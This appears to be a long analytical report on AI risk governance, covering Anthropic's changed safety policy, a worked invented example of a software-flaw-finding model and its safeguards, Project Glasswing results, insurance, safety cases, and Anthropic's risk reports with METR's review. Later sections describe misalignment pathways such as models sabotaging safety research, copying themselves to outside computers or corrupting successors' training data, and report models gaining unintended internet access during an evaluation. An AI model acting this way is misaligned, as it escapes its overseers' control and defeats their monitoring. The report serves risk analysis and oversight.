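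Three of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic develops a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its protections match theirs. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. When a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and a separate trust must both approve it, and Anthropic must explain the comparison in its published risk report.

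Williams and Freund, in their GovAI assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were negative at first but became more positive. They thought the company had three options: keep the promise and fall behind; keep it and then use the exception, which would reward arguments that its added risk was small; or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third because they thought an honest account of constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. They also noted that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

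Their concerns were serious, however. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable, and other companies may weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. Anthropic also used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if others did not follow. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if others adopt strong ones, or if it has a clear lead.

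Some critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Many people had understood the commitment to pause as binding, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave that impression and did not correct it. The exception that had been in the policy since 2023 is a weak defence, because it was very narrow at first and few readers would have expected it to become the main rule. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic had signed.

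The collective-action argument is strongest for misuse, where criminals can switch to a rival's model, and weaker for loss of control, where every unsafe model adds its own danger. It also leaves open how long a company can sustain a pause. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced a delay in training the company's next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Companies can therefore stop for weeks without a rule requiring it. But these decisions were voluntary, and there was no published limit that outsiders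 could have used to predict them.

If the developer of the flaw-finding model copied Anthropic's list of thresholds, it would have no threshold for its main risk. Williams and Freund report that the February version removed its references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had only been keeping under assessment.

### Who should set the limit

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that AI developers are often left to set their own risk tolerances. A developer knows its model best and can set a limit immediately. But it profits from the release while others bear much of the harm, and it can loosen the limit whenever a model fails to meet it. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot tell what it is.

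A regulator can bind a company's rivals too, which would remove much of the collective action problem. In its policy, Anthropic names third-party governance of all leading developers as probably the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation. According to UA.News, Amodei's essay proposes a US law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared limits, but on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits are capability thresholds and would still need to be linked to harm.

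Regulation also has limits. A national regulator cannot easily bind developers abroad, and it would depend on the companies for most of its information. The FAA can enforce its figure because engineers have failure data for aircraft parts. If a regulator imposed the same figure on AI today, nobody could show whether a model met it.

The people who may be harmed have the strongest claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable. Security experts can estimate the chance of an outage, but that does not entitle them to decide how much danger hospital patients should accept in exchange for better software tools. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to use public input, such as panels of affected groups. These panels are hard to run well because few people have a settled view on whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is too high, and their answers may depend on how the question is worded. It would help to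 show a panel the total risk from all the models in use, alongside the risk limits for aircraft and nuclear plants.

These difficulties suggest dividing the work. Legislators, after consulting the public, could set the acceptable severity and chance of harm. A regulator could turn these into indicators and margins, and the companies could choose the safeguards. Until such a law exists, the developer of the flaw-finding model has to set its own limits. Campos and colleagues recommend that such developers consult the public, document their tolerance and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. The developer would have to justify its limit of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times looser than the point at which British regulators call a nuclear plant's risk of death unacceptable, although the harms are different.

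The developer should also publish the limits, with their dates, before it has the final estimates. If it raised the second limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 a week before release, the model would pass that limit without any safeguards, and only the dated record would show that it passed because the limit had been raised.

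## Reducing dual-use risk while keeping the beneficial use

Without safeguards, the flaw-finding model fails both of the developer's invented limits. Like the wholesaler with its warehouse, the developer can avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk. Each option works differently here because defenders also need the ability that creates the risk.

| Treatment | The warehouse | The flaw-finding model | Who bears the cost |
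|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Close the warehouse | Withhold the model, or leave out its most dangerous functions | Defenders, who go without the tool |
| Reduce | Install sprinklers | Remove training material, filter requests, vet users, keep the weights private | Legitimate users whose work the safeguards block or delay |
| Transfer | Insure the stock | Insure against claims, or make customers liable by contract | Victims whom no policy or contract covers |
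| Accept | Live with the remaining chance of fire | Release the model with the remaining risk | Outsiders who never agreed to it |

A developer that withholds its model removes only the risk that model adds, which may be small if a competitor already sells a similar one, whereas a wholesaler that closes its warehouse ends the risk of fire there.

Avoidance can be partial. For example, the model might explain a flaw in code that a user shows it, but not search whole programs by itself or build a working demonstration of an attack. But security engineers also need the withheld functions. Cornelißen (2026) advises software teams in *Glasswing*, an article for a German technology site, to treat a report without a repeatable demonstration as only a candidate flaw.

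Most of the developer's options are ways to reduce risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts safe design first, then guards, then information for users, and the developer can try them in that order.

### Removing the ability during training

The closest equivalent to safe design is to keep dangerous material out of a model's training. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It found hacking material in both the model's training text and its reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for success. The company removed the material from both and kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

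Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures, testing how well each could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The version without the measures scored 90.5% and the model with them scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The measures therefore lowered the score by about a tenth but doubled the failures, from 9.5% of the test to 19%. The Next Web (2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%, so the measures reversed only about a sixth of the gain from one model to the next.

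The two versions were otherwise similar, so the comparison is good evidence that removing material lowers this ability, but it is weak evidence about harm because criminals can try again. If every failure were due to chance, a second attempt would raise the scores to 99.1% and 96.4%, removing most of the difference. Some tasks are probably beyond one version however often it tries, so the true effect lies between the single-attempt difference and this smaller one.

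Filtering training data may work better for dangers other than hacking. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that it can durably keep models ignorant of complex scientific subjects, but does not rid them of simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is hard to filter out because it uses the same skills as writing and repairing code, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering is also expensive and error-prone, and it can lower the quality of the remaining data.

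Removing a capability from a model takes it away from every user, so a hospital's engineer loses it along with a criminal, and the developer cannot make exceptions. Developers can also train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, or use "unlearning" methods to suppress knowledge it already has. These methods cost less than retraining the model from scratch, but Ziosi and colleagues find that determined users can restore the suppressed abilities.

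### Filtering requests

The rarer criminals are among a model's users, the more legitimate questions a filter blocks for each dangerous one it stops. In an invented example, a model that finds software flaws receives 100,000 security questions a day, 100 of them from criminals. A filter that stops 90% of the criminals' questions and wrongly stops 5% of the others will block 90 dangerous questions and 4,995 legitimate ones. Cutting the rate of wrong blocks to 0.5% would let through about 4,500 more legitimate questions a day, while stopping every criminal's question would block only ten more.

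Better filters cannot remove the problem entirely, because a criminal and an engineer may send the same question about the same program. Telling them apart requires information about the user. Anthropic's filters for biological and chemical weapons apply to users in general, but trusted users can get exemptions.

Developers also monitor use over time, since a single request may look harmless. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests running cheap automated checks on everything and having people review what those checks flag. This saves money and exposes fewer private conversations to staff. Monitoring lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the warnings, for example by closing an account.

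### Vetted access and staged release

Under vetted access, the developer checks a user's identity and purpose before allowing use of the model's strongest functions. In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a small group, then expands access as evidence comes in. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of cybersecurity professionals who get a model early and fix flaws before the public can use it.

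In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to more than 40 organisations responsible for important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks by itself. In May, Anthropic still intended to release models of this class generally, but only with stronger safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic held that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. Security professionals can also apply for approval to use Anthropic's other models with fewer restrictions.

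Vetting is harder for some legitimate users than others. Large companies can prove who they are and have staff to handle the paperwork. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains a small program may not, even though thousands of products may include that program. Vetting also fails when someone steals an approved account or an approved employee turns dishonest.

Concentrating the work creates another risk. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, told IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) that a store of unrepaired flaws would be a big target for governments and criminals. Until the agreed period of secrecy ends, Anthropic's public list of its findings withholds the details and shows only a code computed from each finding. Outsiders can later use the code to check that Anthropic did not change the record.

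Staged release gives defenders time to repair flaws before criminals get a comparable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that models with published weights are four to seven months behind the leaders, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. After that time, anyone who downloads such a model may be able to exploit flaws that defenders have found but not repaired.

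### Keeping the weights private

Filters, vetting and monitoring all depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, other people can run the model without these safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Removing training material changes the model itself, so it still has an effect after the weights are published. That makes it a sensible choice for Moonshot, which planned from the start to publish K3.1 Pro's weights. Refusals are a weaker protection. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers found the earlier Kimi K3's refusals did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks.

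Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal-risk argument that uses the strongest existing models as the baseline, but many of those models are protected by filters and vetting. A slightly weaker open model without these safeguards may help a criminal more than a stronger model that refuses.

Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. Moonshot points out that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Organisations that cannot send their code to an outside company for legal or security reasons may need an open model to inspect it with AI. Publishing weights cannot be undone, so a developer can first offer the model through its own service and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it.

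### Telling users what to do

Information for users comes last in Guide 51's order, and it does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse because a criminal will not follow the instructions. It is more useful for preventing accidents; for example, a security team that reads "do not test on live systems" is less likely to crash a hospital's network.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Project Glasswing tests whether giving defenders a strong tool makes software safer. The public evidence covers only the flaws that Anthropic itself looked for in open-source software. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed these totals for 2 November 2026.

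| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower figure of 217. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of flaws Anthropic's list marks as "fixed", while 629 counts every flaw for which a maintainer has published a repair. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone but does not make its numbers wrong.

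Some of the backlog is new, since about 63% of the entries on Anthropic's list were added after 8 September and finders usually give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw. But the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 over the same weeks, so older flaws were not being fixed quickly either. The main bottleneck is people's time. The outside firms have confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic has passed on only 1,862 through that route. It sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, and these may include false alarms.

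False alarms take up time that maintainers could spend on repairs. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of real flaws applies only to the findings that the outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, published 34 reports he received from the project and had assessed 25 of them. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to VulnCheck. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

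The dashboard leaves out what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products, where the results may be much better. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's models to find and repair 271 bugs in a single version of Firefox (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). Mozilla has paid engineers and wrote its own software to sort the findings, and many open-source projects have neither. Vetted access therefore seems to help most where the same organisation can both find and repair a flaw.

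None of these figures measures harm. Repairing a flaw reduces harm only if a criminal would have found it and users install the repair. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The low number could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders dealt with them in time.

### What the rise in recorded flaws means

The wider statistics have the same limits. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each known software flaw a number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI, though part of it comes from organisations adding old records.

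The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the total has doubled, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) puts the company's 2025 total at 884. Such lists include flaws recorded in earlier years, so the comparison with newly recorded flaws is rough.

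Other counts differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google's researchers found the number of newly exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. The US government's list showed no rise by July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). The lists have different rules for what counts as exploited, and none records how many victims each flaw had or how much they lost.

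A newly recorded flaw can be good news, because the flaw already existed and defenders now know about it. Google's staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws that the company fixed in one update to its Chrome browser. But publication also informs attackers. After VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigerators, it detected the first attempt to exploit one within 1 hour and 40 minutes. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the device in March.

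Google's researchers think that most of the growth in exploitation comes from attackers who quickly turn published flaws into working attacks, possibly by using AI tools to analyze the patches. This is the "Exposure" step in the developer's scenario. A flaw-finding model could therefore lower the chance at "Discovery" and raise it at "Exposure", and researchers cannot tell from the national totals which effect is larger. To find out, they would need to compare losses among firms whose software suppliers had the model with losses among similar firms whose suppliers did not.

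### Safeguards for the flaw-finding model

The developer first adds filters, monitoring and limits on use, which it estimates cut the added risk by 60%. It then considers offering searches of whole programs and working demonstrations only to vetted users, which would bring the total cut to 85%. All figures in this table are invented.

| Safeguards | Added harm from ordinary attacks (limit: $50 million a year) | Added yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion (limit: 1 in 1,000) |
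|---|---|---|
| None | $61 million: fails | 1 in 200: fails |
| Filters, monitoring and limits on use (60% cut) | $24 million: passes | 1 in 500: fails |
| The same, with the strongest functions for vetted users only (85% cut) | About $9 million: passes | About 1 in 1,300: passes |

If the developer had considered only ordinary attacks, it would have stopped after the first set of safeguards, but it must also meet the limit on large losses. The first set leaves 40% of the added risk. Vetting, the second set, must bring this down to 15%, which means removing more than three-fifths of what remains.

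The final result is only narrowly within the limit. An 80% cut would put the chance of a large loss exactly at the limit, so the model would fail if the developer had overestimated its safeguards by more than five percentage points. The threefold safety margin the developer considered under the EU's code would require a cut of about 93%. The table also uses the same cut for both kinds of harm, but the groups able to attack widely shared software are probably more skilled and better at posing as honest companies. If the safeguards removed only 70% of the risk from those groups, the chance of a large loss would be about 1 in 670 and the model would fail.

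The developer can test this by hiring people to apply for access under false identities, and by checking that each safeguard is running. It should count defenders' repairs as reducing risk only once suppliers have made them and users have installed them, because Glasswing's results show that reports can pile up for months.

Under this arrangement, anyone can still ask the model to explain a flaw and suggest a repair, so most users keep a useful product. The hospital's engineer has to apply for access to the rest, and the volunteer maintainer needs a way to qualify without an employer, perhaps by showing control of the project's code. The developer can measure the burden on honest users by tracking how many days applications take and what share of rejected applicants win on appeal. If honest users wait for weeks, some will switch to an open model with no safeguards, and the developer will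 lose both the customers and the ability to monitor their work.

### What insurance can and cannot do

The developer can transfer some of its own losses to an insurer. Insurers pool many losses that happen independently, and AI can break that condition. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and hardly ever more than $25 million. If all the firms rely on the same model, and that model has a 1% chance of failing them all, the average is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. (These figures are invented too.)

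An executive at the insurance broker Aon made the same point to the Financial Times in November 2025, saying that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a single AI failure that led to thousands of claims at once. The newspaper reported that three American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies.

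Other insurers began to cover AI failures. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to offer cover for claims against companies whose AI tools perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combined insurance with a safety standard and audits. Such policies suit risks like a bank's chatbot misstating a fee, because the loss is limited and the chatbot's error rate is measurable. The audits can also reduce harm if insurers charge less for better safeguards. But insurance can also increase harm, because a developer that no longer pays for its failures has less reason to prevent them.

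The largest AI developers have little insurance compared with the harm they might cause. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even the higher amount would pay for only 3% of the hypothetical $10 billion outage. The victims' own cyber insurance might not cover the rest. After the NotPetya attack, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the dispute lasted for years. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

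Society as a whole is hard to insure, mainly because nobody outside it can take on the loss. An outage that damages most of the economy harms insurers' customers, investments and reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) at the same time. Governments sometimes cover the most extreme losses, as the United States does for terrorism, but taxpayers then bear the cost. Money cannot reverse deaths, and a liability policy pays only when someone proves that the policyholder was responsible.

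After adding safeguards and buying insurance, the developer still imposes about $9 million a year in expected harm and a 1 in 1,300 yearly chance of a very large loss. If it accepts this remaining risk, it does so on behalf of small firms and hospital patients, so it should record who made the decision and who will bear the harm. It could also fund the maintainers who repair shared software, which would make attacks less likely to succeed.

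## Deciding on release, reporting the risk and revising the rating

The developer of the flaw-finding model can now use its estimates, limits and safeguards to decide whether to release the model, restrict it to certain users or functions, delay it until it has better safeguards or evidence, or stop work on it. Leading developers used several of these options in 2026. Anthropic offered the same weights in two forms, according to a security practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release with broad filters, while only invited organisations could use Mythos 5. OpenAI cancelled the release of one model and paused part of its training for two weeks.

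A company also needs to decide about using a model internally, even if it never releases the model to the public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company reviewed the risk before its staff began to use the model widely, and started in settings with better controls. The flaw-finding model needs a similar decision months before anyone considers a public release.

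### Which estimate governs

All the figures in this example are invented. Filters, monitoring and vetted access cut the model's added risk by 85%, and the limit is an added 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a loss above $1 billion. The table shows how these safeguards change each of the developer's three estimates and their average. The last column shows a tighter option, in which only a few dozen suppliers and maintainers of widely shared software get the model. The developer guesses that this would cut the risk by 99%.

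| Added yearly chance before safeguards | After an 85% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 13,000: passes | 1 in 200,000: passes |
| Central: 1 in 200 | About 1 in 1,300: passes | 1 in 20,000: passes |
| Pessimistic: 1 in 20 | About 1 in 130: fails | 1 in 2,000: passes |
| Average of the three: about 1 in 54 | About 1 in 360: fails | About 1 in 5,400: passes |

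With the 85% cut, the model passes on the central estimate but fails on the pessimistic one by a factor of more than seven. The table does not show which estimate to use, so the person who approves the release must specify one.

The developer itself could not rule out 1 in 20, and the average estimate fails too. The usual objection to basing the decision on the highest estimate, that it favours whoever is most alarmed, is therefore weaker in this case.

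A reasonable rule is to use the pessimistic estimate for steps the developer cannot reverse, such as publishing the weights, and the central estimate for steps it can reverse quickly. A general release through the developer's service falls between the two, because the developer can withdraw access within hours but criminals will keep any flaws they have already found.

The developer can avoid relying on either estimate by first restricting access to the model. Suppliers and maintainers can use it now to start on repairs while the developer runs the test that could rule out the 1 in 20 estimate. The delay is easier to defend if the developer has said which result would end it. If the test rules out 1 in 20 and the other two estimates get equal weight, safeguards that remove 85% of the risk bring the chance down to about 1 in 2,400, which is low enough for a wider release. If the test does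 not rule it out, the safeguards would have to remove 98% of the risk.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated setting. It should explain why the test results can be believed, which a table of passes and failures does not do. Safety cases are well established in British safety regulation. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations submit safety cases to the regulator, and the government made this a legal duty. Operators then had to show why their platforms were safe enough, instead of waiting for an inspector to find a fault.

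Whoever writes a safety case starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the flaw-finding model, the overall claim might be that, on the central estimate, the model adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a loss above $1 billion when the developer runs it on its own computers and offers its strongest functions only to vetted users.

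| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model adds a 1 in 200 chance | The three probabilities behind the estimate, and the experts' reasons | Tests in which the model breaks most of the shared programs it tries |
| The safeguards remove 85% of that | Results from hired attackers, some of whom apply under false identities | A criminal group that passes the vetting |
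| Nobody can use the model without the safeguards | Security tests, and a list of every route to the model | A theft, or a route missing from the list |
| Staff would notice a failure and cut off access in time | Timed drills | A drill in which nobody responds for a week |

Laying the argument out this way shows that all four claims must be true at once. If each is 90% likely to be true and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all four are true is only about two-thirds. Critics can also use the last column to see where to look, so a security expert who knows nothing about forecasting can still challenge the third row.

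The claim applies only to a specific setting. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different filters and users, so each needs its own argument. A case for a model running on the developer's computers does not carry over to published weights, because the second, third and fourth rows no longer hold.

Anthropic's policy has moved towards this kind of argument. Until February 2026, it required an "affirmative case" about misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions) once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. It wrote a report on the risk anyway. Its current policy recommends a "strong argument" rather than a fixed list of tests, because Anthropic cannot yet specify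 which tests will settle the question. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

### Harms that nobody has listed

Critics object that a safety case can cover only the dangers its authors thought of. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, is a good test of this objection, because its argument about misalignment is unusually explicit. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets the argument out. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the total risk into three parts:

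- misalignment that arises by itself and does harm through one of the eight pathways;
- misalignment that arises by itself and does harm in some other way;
- misalignment that somebody has deliberately built in.

Anthropic analyses the first part in detail. It separates known from unknown forms of misalignment and estimates the risk from each by multiplying the chance that it occurs, the expected harm, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. For the second part, the LessWrong author finds little more than an assurance that the company tried its best to think of every pathway. Similarly, thezvi argues that if a company handles eight dangers it prepared for, that is weak evidence about a ninth it did not prepare for.

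Much of the argument about the first part also rests on the single claim that the models cannot yet do serious harm without leaving signs that Anthropic's monitoring would detect. Anthropic accepts that if this claim fails, several others fail too. The absence of alarming evidence is reassuring only if such evidence would have shown up. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and the company noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

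A safety case can also make people overconfident. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who compiled it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because of its 30-year record, and had treated the work as paperwork.

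A safety case is still worth having, since a company without one has the same blind spots and no written claims for a critic to challenge. But the approver should leave room for harms the case doesn't list. If the developer reserved half of its 1 in 1,000 limit for them, the listed routes would have to stay below 1 in 2,000, and the safeguards would have to cut the risk by 90% instead of 80%. The size of the reserve is a guess. Some safeguards, such as starting with few users and keeping the power to switch the model off, also work against harms nobody foresaw.

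### What goes into a risk report

A safety case supports one decision about one setting, while a risk report gives a developer's overall assessment of a risk and the reasoning for it, and the developer revises it regularly. Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk of harmful autonomous action by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible.

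Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. For each of four threats, Anthropic describes:

- the threat model, meaning how the harm could come about, how likely it is and how large it could be;
- the models it considers most relevant;
- what those models can do and how they behave;
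- the mitigations, such as filters, monitoring and security;
- an overall rating of the risk;
- its plans, and how its practice compares with what it recommends for the whole industry.

In the section on sabotage, Anthropic estimates how often a model would have to misbehave in each pathway and how hard the task would be, then grades each reason for reassurance as strong, moderate or weak. In one pathway, a model corrupts the training data of its successors. Anthropic gives a strong grade to the lack of any sign that Claude Opus 4.6 has a motive to do this, and a moderate one to its checks on training data, which cover much of the data but not all. It gives a weak grade to the hope that better tests will expose the problem later. Anthropic rates the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible".

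Each overall assessment covers marginal risk and absolute risk. Marginal risk here means the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk means the risk that the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Marginal risk can look small because competitors are dangerous, a weakness that absolute risk avoids. Absolute risk is still not an estimate of the real total, because other developers may have weaker safeguards.

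The ratings are hard to compare with a risk tolerance because they are words, and thezvi notes that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". By the same account, Anthropic did give figures in the August report for a catastrophe in which a well-resourced group makes a new biological weapon. It estimated the chances that a group would try, succeed and then use the weapon, and put the risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. The high end is about 0.2% a year, twice the limit that the developer in the invented example set for a $1 billion loss, and Anthropic's figures are for a disaster worse than Covid-19. Anthropic rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. thezvi thinks the inputs are too optimistic, especially the 5–20% chance per decade that a finished weapon is used, because accidents can release one too.

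Anthropic also concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because its position lets it do other beneficial work. This is the company's judgement of its own value. The test is also looser than a fixed limit, because a large enough benefit can justify any level of risk.

### METR's review of the February report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines one of the four threats, the danger that AI speeds up research so much that society cannot adapt or loses control. Anthropic had rated this risk very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the rating.

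Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it could not do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what would happen in other fields. Most of its tests had become too easy to distinguish between models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 1% would both have chosen it, so even 16 identical answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

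Five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR found no sign of strong pressure on the five, but warned that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the results. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the questions in one table were about abilities "we don't expect to see".

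METR also objected to the reasoning because Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, and because it considered only full automation. Progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction, provided AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis.

METR nevertheless agreed with the rating. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot yet cite months of that model's public use. A weak argument that led to the right rating for Opus 4.6 would give little protection if reused for its successor.

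METR's review ran from 6 March to 27 April. By the time it finished, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had published a separate assessment of that model on 7 April. METR recommended that future surveys include an answer such as "below 1%", use neutral wording and question more people.

### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The company had renamed the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

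| Threat | February rating | August rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible (corrected to low in August) | Low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

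The higher misalignment rating got most of the press coverage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. thezvi argues that "very low" was never an option, because Anthropic rated one component, deliberately built-in misalignment, as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

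A failed safeguard led to the correction of the February rating. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not block anything on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people recruited by other companies had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Many of those companies could not have screened out someone with dangerous intentions.

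A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have caught, so nobody saw a warning. After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a language model to search all the contractors' messages from the period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

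Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap caused real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search supports that view, though it depends on a language model to notice dangerous conversations. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely that other gaps of this kind existed that it had not found.

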